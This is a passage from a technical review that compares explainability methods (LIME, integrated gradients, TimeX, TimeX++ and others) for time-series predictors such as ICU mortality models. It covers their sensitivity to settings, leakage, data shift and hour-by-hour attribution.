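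The next table shows how closely each explainer matched the true importance. The similarity score takes the smaller of the true importance and the explainer's value at each point and adds these up. A perfect match scores 1. RISE repeatedly hides random parts of the input and gives high scores to parts whose presence coincides with a high prediction. The benchmark also covers silhouette images and tabular data.

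| Explainer | Time series | Images | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.522 | 0.343 | – |
| LIME | 0.442 | 0.293 | 0.560 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.007 | 0.342 | 0.601 |
| Plain gradient | – | 0.378 | 0.980 |
| Integrated gradients | – | 0.380 | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | – | 0.380 | 0.636 |

On time series, LIME came second to RISE on this measure and on the two others in the study, ahead of KernelSHAP and two versions of a related method. The study included no gradient-based explainers for time series, so this result does not show that LIME is better than integrated gradients. The predictor was also very different from a recurrent network. It passed the series through many random filters and fed the results to a linear classifier, and its F1 score was only 0.63.

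LIME used 5,000 altered records to estimate at most 1,251 values on the bird outlines, or about four records per value, whereas the 200 samples it used on ICU data are too few to determine 1,536 cells. Its results on the outlines therefore support the view that its weakness on clinical records comes partly from too few samples. KernelSHAP scored near zero on the same series, which is a reason not to judge linear surrogates as a group. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest that treating each time step as independent and using a small set of background records hurt KernelSHAP, but LIME also gave each time step its own coefficient.

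The design of the tables almost guarantees the plain gradient's score of 0.980. Each table has three inputs with about 100 levels, and the true importance of an input is the effect of lowering it by one level, which is nearly the definition of a derivative. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and LIME compared the input with zero, which measures something different, so their lower scores are not evidence of a fault.

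On the images, the rankings depend heavily on the measure. LIME has the lowest similarity score of the six explainers, at 0.293, but the highest score for separating important points from random ones, at 0.932 compared with 0.510 for integrated gradients. LIME worked on image patches that separated the bird from the background, so it assigned little importance to the background. It was much worse at dividing importance between the wings, beak and tail.

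### What counts as a correct explanation

The ranking of explainers can reverse when the scoring criterion changes, even if the predictor, patients and attributions stay the same. Yeo and colleagues scored each explainer for faithfulness, by removing data, and for clinical plausibility, by checking whether the highest attributions fell on readings that indicate organ failure under SOFA, a standard severity score for ICU patients. A plausibility score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

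| Explainer on STraTS | Faithfulness (AOPC, nearest value) | Plausibility (area under the ROC curve) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.067 | 0.577 |
| WinIT | 0.032 | 0.621 |

WinIT, which measures the effect of removing a variable over windows of time, agreed with the severity score better than integrated gradients did, but was less than half as faithful to the model. The two measures also ranked these explainers in opposite orders on the pretrained transformer and on HyMaTE. A doctor who judged the explainers by their heat maps could easily prefer the less faithful one.

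This distinction explains much of the disagreement over TimeX. Its wins over integrated gradients come from tests of whether an explainer finds the pattern that a researcher inserted or a cardiologist would use, while its losses come from tests that measure changes in the predictor's output. The second kind of test is more relevant to auditing an ICU model, but the evidence from it is narrow. Neither the PyHealth benchmark nor the sparse autoencoder study reports scores for TimeX, so the comparison with integrated gradients on ICU predictions still depends on Jang and colleagues' experiments.

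The evidence against LIME is broader. LIME performs worse than integrated gradients on the mortality GRU and in all nine PyHealth pairs, and TimeSHAP, a closely related method, also performs worse on all five predictors in the sparse autoencoder study. These experiments cover recurrent networks, transformers and a hybrid, and they use several substitute values. However, none of the three teams reports how the gap changes as the number of altered records increases.

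## Why might a surrogate explainer depend on its own data and settings?

A surrogate explainer's attributions come from a second model, whose fit depends on its training data, loss weights, optimiser and random seed. Changing these can change the explanation of a prediction even when the predictor stays the same. Published experiments on TimeX and TimeX++ show that some of these choices have a large effect, but neither method's original paper used ICU data. It is therefore only an inference that poor settings caused TimeX's low scores on the mortality GRU.

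### From a fixed predictor to a changing explanation

Integrated gradients and TimeX take different inputs besides the predictor $F$ and the patient's record $x$:

$$A_{\mathrm{IG}} = A(F, x;\, x', m)$$

$$A_{\mathrm{TimeX}} = H_\theta(x), \qquad \theta = \mathrm{Train}(F, \mathcal{D}, \lambda, \eta, s)$$

Integrated gradients need a reference input $x'$ and a number of steps $m$. TimeX needs a generator $H$ with trained weights $\theta$. Those weights depend on the training records $\mathcal{D}$, the loss settings $\lambda$, the optimiser settings $\eta$ (such as the learning rate) and the random seed $s$. The argument then has four steps:

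1. After training, TimeX computes a patient's attributions from $\theta$ and the record alone.
2. Changing $\mathcal{D}$, $\lambda$, $\eta$ or $s$ can change $\theta$.
3. The attributions can therefore change while the predictor and the patient stay the same.
4. The predictor used the same cells throughout, so two conflicting rankings cannot both be right about which cells it used most.

The argument shows that the explanation can change, but not by how much. Two training runs might give almost the same attributions.

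An explainer's settings can affect how accurately it computes an explanation or change which explanation it computes. In integrated gradients, the number of steps affects accuracy. More steps bring the sum closer to the integral, and completeness lets a user check the result. The reference input changes which integral is computed, and more computation can't determine which reference is right. The sparsity target in TimeX similarly changes which explanation is computed. TimeX's learning rate, number of epochs and seed should affect only accuracy, but it has no equivalent of the completeness check to show how far a trained generator is from the best one.

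### LIME: repeated runs and kernel width

LIME has no training set, but it draws its altered records (often called neighbours) at random, so two runs for one patient can disagree. As a rough estimate, take the twelve-hour windows described earlier, which give 116 parts, and 200 neighbours with equal weights. Suppose the GRU's output differs from the best linear fit by about 0.05, and treat these differences as random noise. Without a penalty, the standard error of each coefficient is about

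$$\frac{2 \times 0.05}{\sqrt{200 - 116 - 2}} = 0.011$$

If one window truly adds 0.020 to the predicted risk and another adds 0.010, LIME would put them in the wrong order in about 26% of runs. With 2,000 neighbours, this falls to about 0.1%. A user can detect this kind of instability by running LIME twice and reduce it by sampling more neighbours.

Sampling more neighbours does not remove the effect of the kernel width. Suppose data preparation copied one high lactate result across two windows, and that the predicted risk falls by 0.20 only if both copies are missing and by 0.05 if blood pressure is missing.

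| Kernel | First lactate window | Second lactate window | Blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very narrow | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| All neighbours weighted equally | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

A narrow kernel gives most of the weight to samples with only one part removed, so each lactate window looks useless because the other is still there. With equal weights, the other window is missing in half the samples, and lactate ranks above blood pressure. Both rows are correct for the same predictor, but the narrow kernel measures the effect of removing a window from a nearly complete record, while equal weights average that effect over records with many parts missing. A very narrow kernel also brings back the instability between seeds that Tan and colleagues found.

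### The settings behind TimeX's results

Queen and colleagues write that TimeX requires few choices from the user. They kept most loss weights constant but changed the optimiser settings from dataset to dataset.

| Dataset | Cells per record | Learning rate | Batch size | Epochs | Sparsity target $r$ | Connectedness weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreqShapes | 50 | 0.001 | 64 | 50 | 0.5 | 2 |
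| SeqComb, one variable | 200 | 0.001 | 64 | 50 | 0.5 | 2 |
| SeqComb, four variables | 800 | 0.001 | 64 | 100 | 0.5 | 2 |
| LowVar | 400 | 0.003 | 64 | 100 | 0.5 | 2 |
| ECG | 360 | 0.0005 | 16 | 5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Brain activity | 178 | 0.0001 | 32 | 50 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Boilers | 720 | 0.0001 | 32 | 50 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Human movement | 10,200 | 0.002 | 32 | 100 | 0.1 | 0 |

The learning rate varies by a factor of 30. The number of epochs varies by a factor of 20, but this exaggerates the difference in training. If four fifths of the 92,511 heart recordings were used for training, five epochs updated the weights about 23,000 times, compared with about 7,900 times in 100 epochs on the four-variable SeqComb data.

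The team also compared validation losses to decide whether to lower the learning rate during training. This is a sensible way to tune a network, but a low loss does not guarantee a correct ranking. If two lactate cells hold the same copied value, a mask that keeps only the first can have the same loss as one that keeps only the second.

Queen and colleagues trained the predictor itself with normalised embeddings for the LowVar, ECG and boiler datasets. They used this option to prevent a poor embedding space when they saw the embeddings collapse. TimeX learns partly from the similarities between patients' embeddings, so it has little to learn from if all the embeddings point the same way. A hospital that audits an existing GRU has to use that model's embeddings as they are.

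These settings give no clear default for the mortality task. The task's grid has 1,536 cells, almost twice as many as the largest grid with $r = 0.5$ but far fewer than the human movement grid, which is the only one with $r = 0.1$ and no connectedness penalty. The task also has 32 variables, more than any dataset in the table.

Liu and colleagues started from similar settings for TimeX++ and describe their tuning as minimal. They also used $r = 0.1$ and no connectedness penalty for human movement, and $r = 0.5$ for the other datasets. But they changed the learning rate on four of the eight datasets, including human movement, where they used 0.0005, a quarter of the TimeX value.

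### What the sparsity target changes

The effect of $r$ on a single cell follows from the sparsity loss given earlier. Let $b$ be the benefit of keeping the cell, meaning the rate at which the other losses fall as its keep-probability $p$ rises. Without the connectedness penalty, and if the generator could set each $p$ freely, the total loss would be lowest when

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log\frac{r}{1-r} + \frac{b}{\lambda_E}$$

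With the usual weight $\lambda_E = 2$, a cell with a benefit of 2 has a keep-probability of 0.73 when $r = 0.5$ and 0.23 when $r = 0.1$. For a cell with no benefit, the corresponding probabilities are 0.50 and 0.10. If the benefits stayed the same, changing $r$ would raise or lower every cell's keep-probability without changing the ranking.

But the benefits do change, because they depend on which other cells TimeX usually keeps. Suppose a lactate result fills nine hourly cells, all with keep-probabilities near $r$. At $r = 0.5$, at least one of the other eight copies survives 99.6% of the time, so any single copy adds almost nothing. At $r = 0.1$, another copy survives only 57% of the time, so each copy adds more. Much like LIME's kernel width, the sparsity target sets how much of the record is present when TimeX evaluates a cell, and it can change whether lactate or blood pressure ranks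 higher.

Queen and colleagues varied $r$ from 0.1 to 0.9 on the one-variable SeqComb data, with all other settings fixed. AUPRC and precision fell at low values of $r$, but all three scores were stable above 0.4. They recommend a value near 0.5, or a lower one if the user expects only a few important cells.

That second piece of advice conflicts with their experiment. In the SeqComb classes with a pattern, the two important stretches cover 10% to 20% of the series, so a user who knew this might set $r$ to about 0.15, which is in the range where quality fell.

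Liu and colleagues ran the same kind of test for TimeX++ on FreqShapes, four-variable SeqComb and ECG. They found stable results for $r$ between 0.4 and 0.7 and lower recall below 0.4. Together, the two tests are fair evidence that $r = 0.5$ is a safe choice on data like these. They are weaker evidence for ICU grids, where copied values create the redundancy that makes $r$ matter.

### Removing a loss is different from changing its weight

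Both teams also retrained their explainers with individual losses removed. The table shows AUPRC against the official answers, with transformer predictors.

| Version | FreqShapes | SeqComb, four variables | ECG |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeX, full | 0.832 | 0.688 | 0.472 |
| TimeX, label consistency only | 0.263 | 0.079 | 0.370 |
| TimeX, behaviour consistency only | 0.232 | 0.076 | 0.162 |
| TimeX++, full | 0.891 | 0.759 | 0.660 |
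| TimeX++ without label consistency | 0.225 | 0.095 | 0.621 |
| TimeX++ without the realism loss | 0.830 | 0.748 | 0.642 |
| TimeX++ without the distance loss | 0.194 | 0.069 | 0.152 |

(The realism loss compares the distributions of real and generated records. The distance loss keeps each generated record close to the reference record.)

TimeX needs both of its consistency losses. With only one, its recall averaged over all thresholds (AUR) is between 0.48 and 0.59 on all three datasets. By definition, AUR equals the average score of the truly important cells. A generator that learned nothing and left every keep-probability at the sparsity target would also average near 0.5, so this may be how TimeX fails. On SeqComb, precision falls to 0.06, which is hardly better than chance because about 4% of the record's cells are important.

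These experiments show that the losses are necessary, but not how carefully a user has to weight them. Removing a loss only tests a weight of zero. An explainer that fails at zero might work equally well at any weight from 0.5 to 5, or it might work only near the published value. Neither paper reports a test of different non-zero weights. The best evidence that the weights are robust is indirect. Each team kept its weights the same across datasets, apart from the connectedness weight.

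Which loss works better can also depend on the data. Queen and colleagues replaced the behaviour consistency loss with a contrastive loss, which pulls the two embeddings of the same record together. AUPRC fell from 0.832 to 0.701 on FreqShapes but rose slightly on ECG, from 0.472 to 0.477.

The most surprising figure in the table is the 0.621 for TimeX++ on ECG without label consistency, the only term in the published objective that contains the predictor. Without that term, TimeX++ gets no information about the model it is supposed to explain, yet it still finds the correct part of the heartbeat better than TimeX (0.472) or integrated gradients (0.418). A high score on this ECG test is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness.

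The distance loss may explain how this happens. The conditioner can reproduce a kept cell exactly, but it cannot predict the random value in a replaced cell, so its expected squared error there is at least the cell's variance. This rewards the generator for keeping the cells that vary most between recordings, regardless of how the predictor uses them. If the recordings are aligned by heartbeat, the most variable cells are probably in the QRS complex, which is the benchmark's ground-truth explanation. In SeqComb, the patterns appear at random positions, so the variance is about the same everywhere, and the version without label consistency fails. Standardised ICU variables also have similar variances, so this effect would help TimeX++ little on the mortality task.

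### The LSTM experiment

The original TimeX paper includes one test with a recurrent predictor, a three-layer bidirectional LSTM that averages its last hidden states. Queen and colleagues used it on three datasets, and Liu and colleagues later added TimeX++. Each table cell gives AUPRC, precision and recall, in that order.

| Explainer | FreqShapes | SeqComb, four variables | ECG |
|---|---|---|---|
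| Integrated gradients | 0.928 / 0.778 / 0.693 | 0.237 / 0.515 / 0.321 | 0.504 / 0.613 / 0.403 |
| TimeX | 0.997 / 0.796 / 0.831 | 0.130 / 0.131 / 0.475 | 0.606 / 0.642 / 0.444 |
| TimeX++ | 0.994 / 0.741 / 0.843 | 0.405 / 0.680 / 0.352 | 0.651 / 0.743 / 0.445 |

TimeX beat integrated gradients on all three measures on FreqShapes and ECG. On SeqComb it did not converge, and its AUPRC was 0.130, against 0.237 for integrated gradients. Its recall of 0.475 is again close to the sparsity target. Queen and colleagues point out that no explainer in their comparison did well on this task. The best, WinIT, reached an AUPRC of 0.352. TimeX++ did converge on SeqComb, which shows that a trained mask generator can.

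TimeX can work well with a recurrent network, since it won on two of the three datasets. It failed on the only dataset with several variables, and that combination of network and data is the most like an ICU mortality model. One failure doesn't establish a pattern, but it shows that training can fail on such data. A hospital's records would have no official answers to expose the failure, but an auditor could check whether the keep-probabilities barely differ between cells and whether the substitute's predictions match the predictor's.

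### The same method in other hands

Liu and colleagues reran TimeX for their own comparison, using the settings from the original code. Two of their results with a CNN predictor differ sharply from the original results, while the scores for integrated gradients are almost unchanged.

| AUPRC with a CNN predictor | TimeX, original | TimeX, rerun | Integrated gradients, original | Integrated gradients, rerun |
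|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreqShapes | 0.994 | 0.749 | 0.996 | 0.991 |
| ECG | 0.784 | 0.640 | 0.495 | 0.495 |

On FreqShapes, TimeX and integrated gradients score equally well in the original results, but integrated gradients scores far higher than TimeX in the newer ones. The original and newer scores for integrated gradients on ECG match to four decimal places, so the newer score may have been copied. On FreqShapes, its two scores differ slightly, which suggests that the method was rerun, perhaps on a newly trained CNN.

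When Liu and colleagues reran both explainers on FreqShapes, TimeX's score fell by 0.245 and that of integrated gradients fell by 0.005. Although Liu's group was testing a competitor to its own method, this is the most direct evidence that a trained surrogate is harder to reproduce than a gradient-based explainer. It does not identify the cause, which could be the seed, the new predictor or a difference in the code.

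To test the effect of the seed directly, one could train several generators with different seeds for the same fixed predictor and compare their attributions for each patient. Neither TimeX paper reports such a test. Both report average scores over five splits of the data, which can stay the same even when the explanations for individual patients change.

### Does TimeX explain a retrained copy?

Liu and colleagues make a more basic objection to TimeX, which fine-tunes a copy of the predictor. Its explanation may be true only of that copy, and the copy may reach the right predictions through label leakage, where the choice of cells reveals the label regardless of what the cells contain.

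Their example is a series of values that are each +1 or −1, with a label that depends only on the value at position $n$. A good explainer would keep that position, but a bad one could keep a +1 from anywhere in the series whenever the label is 0 and a −1 whenever it is 1. A second model trained on these explanations would soon learn this pattern and predict every label correctly, while the original predictor would not, because it uses only the value at position $n$.

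TimeX's generator could learn to encode the original model's prediction in its choice of mask, because it receives the whole record and can infer the prediction first. The surrogate trains alongside the generator, so it could learn to read this code. With a GRU trained on ICU data, for example, the generator could keep high temperatures for patients the GRU predicts will die and normal temperatures for the rest, even if the GRU doesn't use temperature.

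Queen and colleagues reply that testing masks directly on the original predictor also has a problem, because masked records differ from the data it was trained on. Their behaviour consistency loss requires the copy to reproduce the similarities between patients in the predictor's embeddings as well as the right label. TimeX also samples its masks at random during training, which they expect to make the explanations more robust. This sampling would often break a code that depends on keeping particular cells.

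The loss experiments partly support the second reply, because TimeX performs much worse when it has to match only the labels. But the protection depends on the embeddings containing information that the predictions don't. A mortality GRU's final hidden state feeds directly into the risk score, so similarities between patients may mostly reflect their predicted risk. In that case, matching the embeddings would add little to matching the predictions.

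Liu and colleagues overstate part of their case. They say the TimeX loss compares the copy's output with the true label, but it uses the original model's predictions instead. Their objection still applies, because a generator could leak a predicted label just as easily. They also attribute the narrower error bars of TimeX++ in the test that removes the lowest-ranked cells to the absence of leakage. But in their other removal test, which replaces the top 10% of cells on five datasets with each of two substitute values, TimeX++ has the larger standard deviation in eight of ten comparisons.

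TimeX++ tests its masks on the original predictor, which never learned any code, instead of on a retrained copy. It still has the general problem that a trained helper can make a bad mask look good, because its conditioner could restore the information the mask removed. A distance loss discourages this. Without that loss, AUPRC on ECG drops from 0.660 to 0.152, as one would expect if the conditioner rebuilt the record regardless of the mask and left the generator no reason to choose the right cells.

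### New data

A trained explainer can also fail on records unlike those in its training data. Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSAE*, tested this with a new explainer based on a sparse autoencoder. They trained the explainers on ETTh1, a set of energy records used for forecasting, and applied them to held-out ETTh1 records and to ETTh2, which has different seasonal patterns. Faithfulness is the squared change in the prediction after removing the parts the explainer marked as relevant. Higher values are better in every column.

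| Explainer | AUPRC, ETTh1 | AUPRC, ETTh2 | Faithfulness, ETTh1 | Faithfulness, ETTh2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.418 | 0.388 | 1.36 | 1.28 |
| TimeX | 0.702 | 0.611 | 1.71 | 1.66 |
| TimeX++ | 0.719 | 0.628 | 1.78 | 1.73 |
| TimeSAE | 0.741 | 0.641 | 2.12 | 2.09 |

AUPRC fell by 0.091, or about 13%, for both TimeX and TimeX++, and by 0.030, or 7%, for integrated gradients. Since integrated gradients have no training data of their own, their drop roughly shows the new data's effect on the predictor and on the difficulty of the task. The other 0.06 of the surrogates' drop may come from how they were trained.

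The faithfulness scores follow a different pattern, with TimeX and TimeX++ losing about 3% and integrated gradients losing 6%. TimeSAE lost 0.100 in AUPRC, more than any of the others, although Oublal and colleagues conclude that it degrades much less than earlier methods.

The study also tests four larger changes, such as moving from weather to energy data. TimeX scores higher than integrated gradients in all four, with AUPRC between 0.572 and 0.648 compared with 0.352 to 0.411. The table has no matching scores on familiar data for these cases, so it doesn't show how much each explainer's score dropped.

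Some figures in the study need checking. Integrated gradients have a faithfulness of 1.36 on ETTh1 in one table and 1.00 in another. TimeSAE's two ETTh1 scores, 0.741 and 2.12, also appear as its scores on FreqShapes, a different dataset.

The scores are averages over ten seeds, and the standard deviation of AUPRC on ETTh1 is 0.050 for TimeX and 0.047 for integrated gradients. Integrated gradients give the same result for a fixed predictor and record, so their variation must come from something else, such as retraining the predictor. TimeX's standard deviation is similar, so there is no sign that its own seed adds much to the variation in its average score.

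Gaps in a record can also hurt TimeX's performance. Queen and colleagues dropped about 15% of the time steps from the four-variable SeqComb data and trained on what remained. TimeX's AUPRC fell from 0.688 on complete series to 0.434, and its recall fell from 0.387 to 0.196. The AUPRC of integrated gradients fell from 0.330 to 0.286, but their recall rose from 0.258 to 0.372. TimeX still had the higher AUPRC, but its score had dropped by 37%, compared with 13% for integrated gradients.

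Gradient-based explainers can also perform worse on new data. In the test by Yeo and colleagues, the faithfulness score of integrated gradients fell by almost half on more recent ICU patients, even though this method does not train an explainer.

### Gradient-based explainers have settings too

TIMING's three settings are the number of segments that keep their true values, the minimum segment length, and the maximum segment length. The table gives the CPD for each of the twelve combinations that Jang and colleagues tried on the mortality task, measured after 50 removals with zero as the substitute value.

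| Number of segments | 1 to 10 hours | Exactly 10 hours | 1 to 48 hours | 10 to 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.345 | 0.347 | 0.354 | 0.356 |
| 50 | 0.351 | 0.355 | 0.365 | 0.366 |
| 100 | 0.354 | 0.358 | 0.365 | 0.363 |

Allowing long segments raises the score in every row of the table. The scores span a range of 0.021, which is as large as the standard error of each score, and they differ by only 0.004 when the average is the substitute value. The paper's text gives these ranges as 0.019 and 0.04, which do not match its table. Even the worst combination scores more than five times as high as TimeX, which scores 0.064.

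TIMING's settings therefore cannot explain its lead over TimeX. A different reference input might have a larger effect, but the table includes no test of this.

The competing papers also tuned methods unevenly. Queen and colleagues adjusted TimeX for each dataset but ran integrated gradients with Captum's defaults, including the default reference input. Jang and colleagues report testing different settings for TIMING but not for TimeX or TimeX++. In both papers, the researchers' own method performed best on their main measures.

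### Which settings did TimeX have on MIMIC-III?

The TIMING paper does not give the settings for TimeX and TimeX++ on the mortality task or mention any tuning. The two original papers list settings only for non-ICU datasets, and none of the three papers reports a sweep of either method's settings on ICU data.

This can be partly checked on the other datasets in the same study. Liu and colleagues published TimeX++ settings for five of them, and Jang and colleagues measured CPD on all five after replacing 10% of the cells with zero.

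| Dataset | Published settings for TimeX++ | Integrated gradients | TimeX++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | No | 0.549 | 0.074 |
| Human movement | Yes | 0.573 | 0.070 |
| Boilers | Yes | 0.752 | 0.208 |
| Brain activity | Yes | 0.054 | 0.032 |
| Wafer (factory sensors) | Yes | 0.500 | 0.000 |
| Freezer (power demand) | Yes | 0.405 | 0.216 |

TimeX++ trails on every dataset, including those for which good settings were available. If Jang and colleagues used the published settings, the lack of settings for ICU data cannot fully explain its low score on MIMIC-III.

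On Wafer, however, TimeX++ had a CPD of 0.000, meaning that removing the 10% of cells it ranked highest left the predictions practically unchanged. When Liu and colleagues removed their top 10% on the same dataset, the area under the ROC curve of a transformer fell to 0.40, while removing random cells left it at 0.99. The two studies used different predictors, but such a large gap suggests that TimeX++ failed to train in the later study or that the software ranked its cells incorrectly. A similar failure could have occurred on MIMIC-III without producing an obvious zero.

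This comparison leaves out TimeX, so there is even less evidence about it. Its CPD on the GRU would have to rise more than fivefold to match integrated gradients. In Enguehard's tests of Extrmask, changing one penalty weight moved recall from 0.75 to 0.08, so a setting can have that large an effect on a mask-based explainer. Failed training, or a substitute that relies on different cells from the GRU, could also explain the low score. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to train TimeX on the same GRU with several seeds and sparsity targets, confirm that each substitute matches the GRU's predictions, and measure CPD each time.

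## What goes wrong when explanations are read hour by hour?

Most of the mortality comparisons explain one prediction per patient, made after 48 hours. A bedside monitoring system recalculates the risk every hour or every few minutes, and doctors often want to know why it has just gone up. Explainers designed for a single prediction can give nearly all the credit to the newest readings, credit readings taken after the hour being explained, or keep highlighting an old abnormality that has not changed. Some of these are faults in the explainer, but when early hours get little credit, the explanation may be accurate because the predictor no longer uses them.

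### One grid for every prediction

Each time a model updates its risk estimate, explaining it requires a new grid of attributions, one for each variable at each time step. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (Yadav and Subbian, 2025) examines such grids for a model trained on HiRID, a Swiss ICU database. The model predicts every five minutes whether circulatory failure will begin within 12 hours. A seven-day stay has 231 variables and 2,016 time steps, so each grid has 465,696 cells. Explaining every prediction for that stay would produce about 939 million attributions.

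Yadav and Subbian applied 14 explainers to a CrossFormer, which uses attention and is not recurrent. A mask is meant to stop each of its predictions from using later time steps. The explainers included integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, Dynamask and Extrmask, but not LIME or TimeX. Yadav and Subbian studied two patients and judged the heat maps by eye, without removal tests, so their findings illustrate possible problems but don't establish how common they are.

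Gradient-based explainers gave the highest attributions to the current time step and almost none to earlier ones. Attribution grids for two predictions five minutes apart also differed considerably, which Yadav and Subbian consider a failure because a patient's condition should not change much in five minutes. But if the newest readings get nearly all the attribution, the high values must move to new cells at every update, even when the model treats each set of readings the same way. Aligning the grids by the age of each reading would show whether the model's behaviour had changed.

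The choice of predictions is also questionable because both patients were already in circulatory failure at those time steps. The task excludes patients in failure, so the model may never have learned what to predict there.

### Why early hours get little credit

In a recurrent network, the derivative for an early reading passes back through every later step. Each step multiplies it by a factor, so it shrinks in the same way as the old content of a GRU unit. With a factor of 0.9 per hour, only $0.9^{47}$, or 0.7%, of the derivative remains after it passes back from hour 48 to hour 1. The table shows how much remains for different factors and distances.

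| Factor per step | 12 steps back | 24 steps back | 47 steps back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 89% | 79% | 62% |
| 0.95 | 54% | 29% | 9% |
| 0.90 | 28% | 8% | 0.7% |

Shorter time steps make the problem worse. With five-minute steps, 47 hours is 564 steps, and even a factor of 0.99 leaves only 0.3%.

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, approximate the factor for an LSTM as

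$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}} \approx o_t \odot (1 - \tanh^2(c_t)) \odot f_t$$

The published approximation overstates how much the derivative shrinks. Along the LSTM's memory, only the forget gate $f_t$ multiplies the derivative at every step, while the output gate and the slope of the tanh apply once, at the end. If the forget gate is 0.99 and the other two terms multiply to 0.64, the approximation leaves about $5 \times 10^{-10}$ of the derivative after 47 steps, but the path through the memory leaves 40%.

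An experiment by Ismail and colleagues helps to tell whether a predictor has lost information or the explanation is faulty. They trained LSTMs on artificial series of 100 steps, in which a block of raised or lowered values determined the class. They then measured how well the plain gradient overlapped with the block.

| Position of the block | LSTM accuracy | Overlap (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
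| Steps 0 to 30 | 53.4% | 0.000 |
| Steps 30 to 70 | 98.6% | 0.000 |
| Steps 70 to 100 | 100.0% | 0.019 |

With an early block, the LSTM did little better than chance. It had evidently not learned to use the block, so the gradient explanation was faithful in giving it no credit. With a middle block, the LSTM classified almost every series correctly and must have used the block, but the gradient still did not highlight it. Saturation could be part of the reason, because the overlap score depends on the size of the gradients as well as their location, and a confident classifier can have small gradients everywhere. Integrated gradients might do better, but Ismail and colleagues tested only the plain gradient.

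An auditor can check a real predictor by replacing everything before the last 12 hours with typical values. If the predictions barely change, there is little reason to expect large attributions in the early part of the grid. If they change a lot but the early attributions are small, the explainer has missed the influence of those earlier hours.

*Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021) offers a different remedy, a training procedure that makes an LSTM's gradients identify informative inputs at any position. The procedure may help someone building a new model, but not someone auditing an existing one.

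The crowding in the HiRID study may occur because the newest readings are the most useful. The task defines circulatory failure by lactate together with low blood pressure or drugs that support the circulation, so current values are good predictors of what will happen next. Repeated multiplication through recurrent steps cannot explain the crowding, because attention connects distant time steps directly.

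### Readings from the future

Yadav and Subbian also found that occlusion, ablation and permutation methods, which alter inputs and record the change in output, assigned importance to observations made after the prediction. If the predictor does not use later time steps, changing a reading at step 201 cannot change its output at step 200, so the correct attribution for that reading is zero.

A non-zero score after step 200 therefore needs an explanation. An occlusion window that spans both sides of step 200 can give the same score to every cell it covers, including later ones. The software may also have combined the effects on several predictions. Or the predictor itself may let later readings influence earlier predictions. CrossFormer groups time steps into segments, and a mask that works on whole segments could allow this within a segment.

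Changing only the later readings and rerunning the model would test for a leak. Otherwise, the simplest remedy is to give the explainer only the record as it existed at the time of the prediction.

### Learned masks as a remedy

Yadav and Subbian recommend learned masks such as Dynamask and Extrmask. In their two patients, these masks produced smoother attributions that rose as circulatory failure approached. But Dynamask's training rewards smoothness, so a smooth map is not evidence that the predictor used the readings that way.

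The masks also give each reading one score for the whole stay, whereas the gradient-based methods produce a separate grid for each prediction. A blood pressure reading at step 150 can get a high score because it affected any later prediction. This could explain why the masks highlight readings before the onset of failure, but a mask does not show which readings produced the predicted risk at step 200. A mask computed on a complete stay also uses information from later in the stay, which a doctor at the bedside would not have yet.

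### Why risk is high and why it has risen

A predicted risk of 50% means something different for a patient whose risk was 10% an hour ago than for one whose risk was 90%. Ordinary attributions explain the current 50% in both cases, not the change over the past hour. A heart rate that has been high for two days may account for much of the current risk, but not for a rise in the last hour.

For an explainer that satisfies completeness, such as integrated gradients with a fixed reference input, the change between two predictions is the difference between two sets of attributions. In *Delta-XAI*, Kim divides it into three parts. If $A^{(1)}$ and $A^{(2)}$ are the attributions for the earlier and later predictions, then

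$$F(x^{(2)}) - F(x^{(1)}) = \sum_{\text{new hours}} A^{(2)} + \sum_{\text{shared hours}} \left(A^{(2)} - A^{(1)}\right) - \sum_{\text{dropped hours}} A^{(1)}$$

Many monitoring models use only the last 48 hours of data, so the oldest hour is dropped as each new one arrives. Suppose the predicted risk rises from 0.30 at hour 60 to 0.45 at hour 61. A new blood pressure reading contributes 0.08, and the contribution of an earlier lactate value grows by 0.04. The remaining 0.03 comes from dropping hour 13, which contained a reassuring reading that had contributed −0.03. A fifth of the rise therefore does not reflect any change in the patient.

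Subtracting one explanation from another does not work for explainers without completeness. When Kim did this with Dynamask, the CPD for the change in risk was 0.14 thousandths. Directly explaining the difference between the two predictions, treated as the output of a single model, raised it to 11.72.

### Temporal integrated gradients

Hardt, Rajkomar and colleagues had already adapted integrated gradients to explain a rise in risk in *Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts* (2019). They kept the formula but changed the reference input. The reference matches the patient's real record up to a chosen time, such as the doctor's last visit. After that, it replaces each new result with the variable's last value before the chosen time.

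In one example, a patient's temperature is 99.0 °F at noon, then 100.1, 100.2 and 100.9 at 1, 2 and 3 pm. To explain the change since 1:30 pm, the reference uses 99.0, 100.1, 100.1 and 100.1. The first two readings get no credit because they match the reference, and the last two get credit for rises of 0.1 and 0.8 degrees.

The attributions add up to the current risk minus the risk the model would predict if every new result had repeated the previous one. This is not quite the whole rise since 1:30 pm, because the passage of time and the extra tests can also change the prediction, and the reference includes both.

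Hardt and colleagues tested the method on 40 mortality alerts from MIMIC-III. An ICU doctor and two medical students judged whether each method's top three laboratory or bedside results showed that the patient had deteriorated. A second test used acute kidney injury, whose definition determines the correct answer. The table gives the share of correct selections, with 95% intervals for the alerts.

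| Method | Mortality alerts | Kidney injury |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal integrated gradients | 0.57 (0.47–0.68) | 0.55 |
| Odds ratio, recent results only | 0.52 (0.42–0.62) | 0.53 |
| Attention, recent results only | 0.33 (0.23–0.43) | 0.30 |
| Plain gradient, recent results only | 0.31 (0.23–0.39) | 0.52 |
| Random choice | 0.24 (0.16–0.33) | 0.10 |

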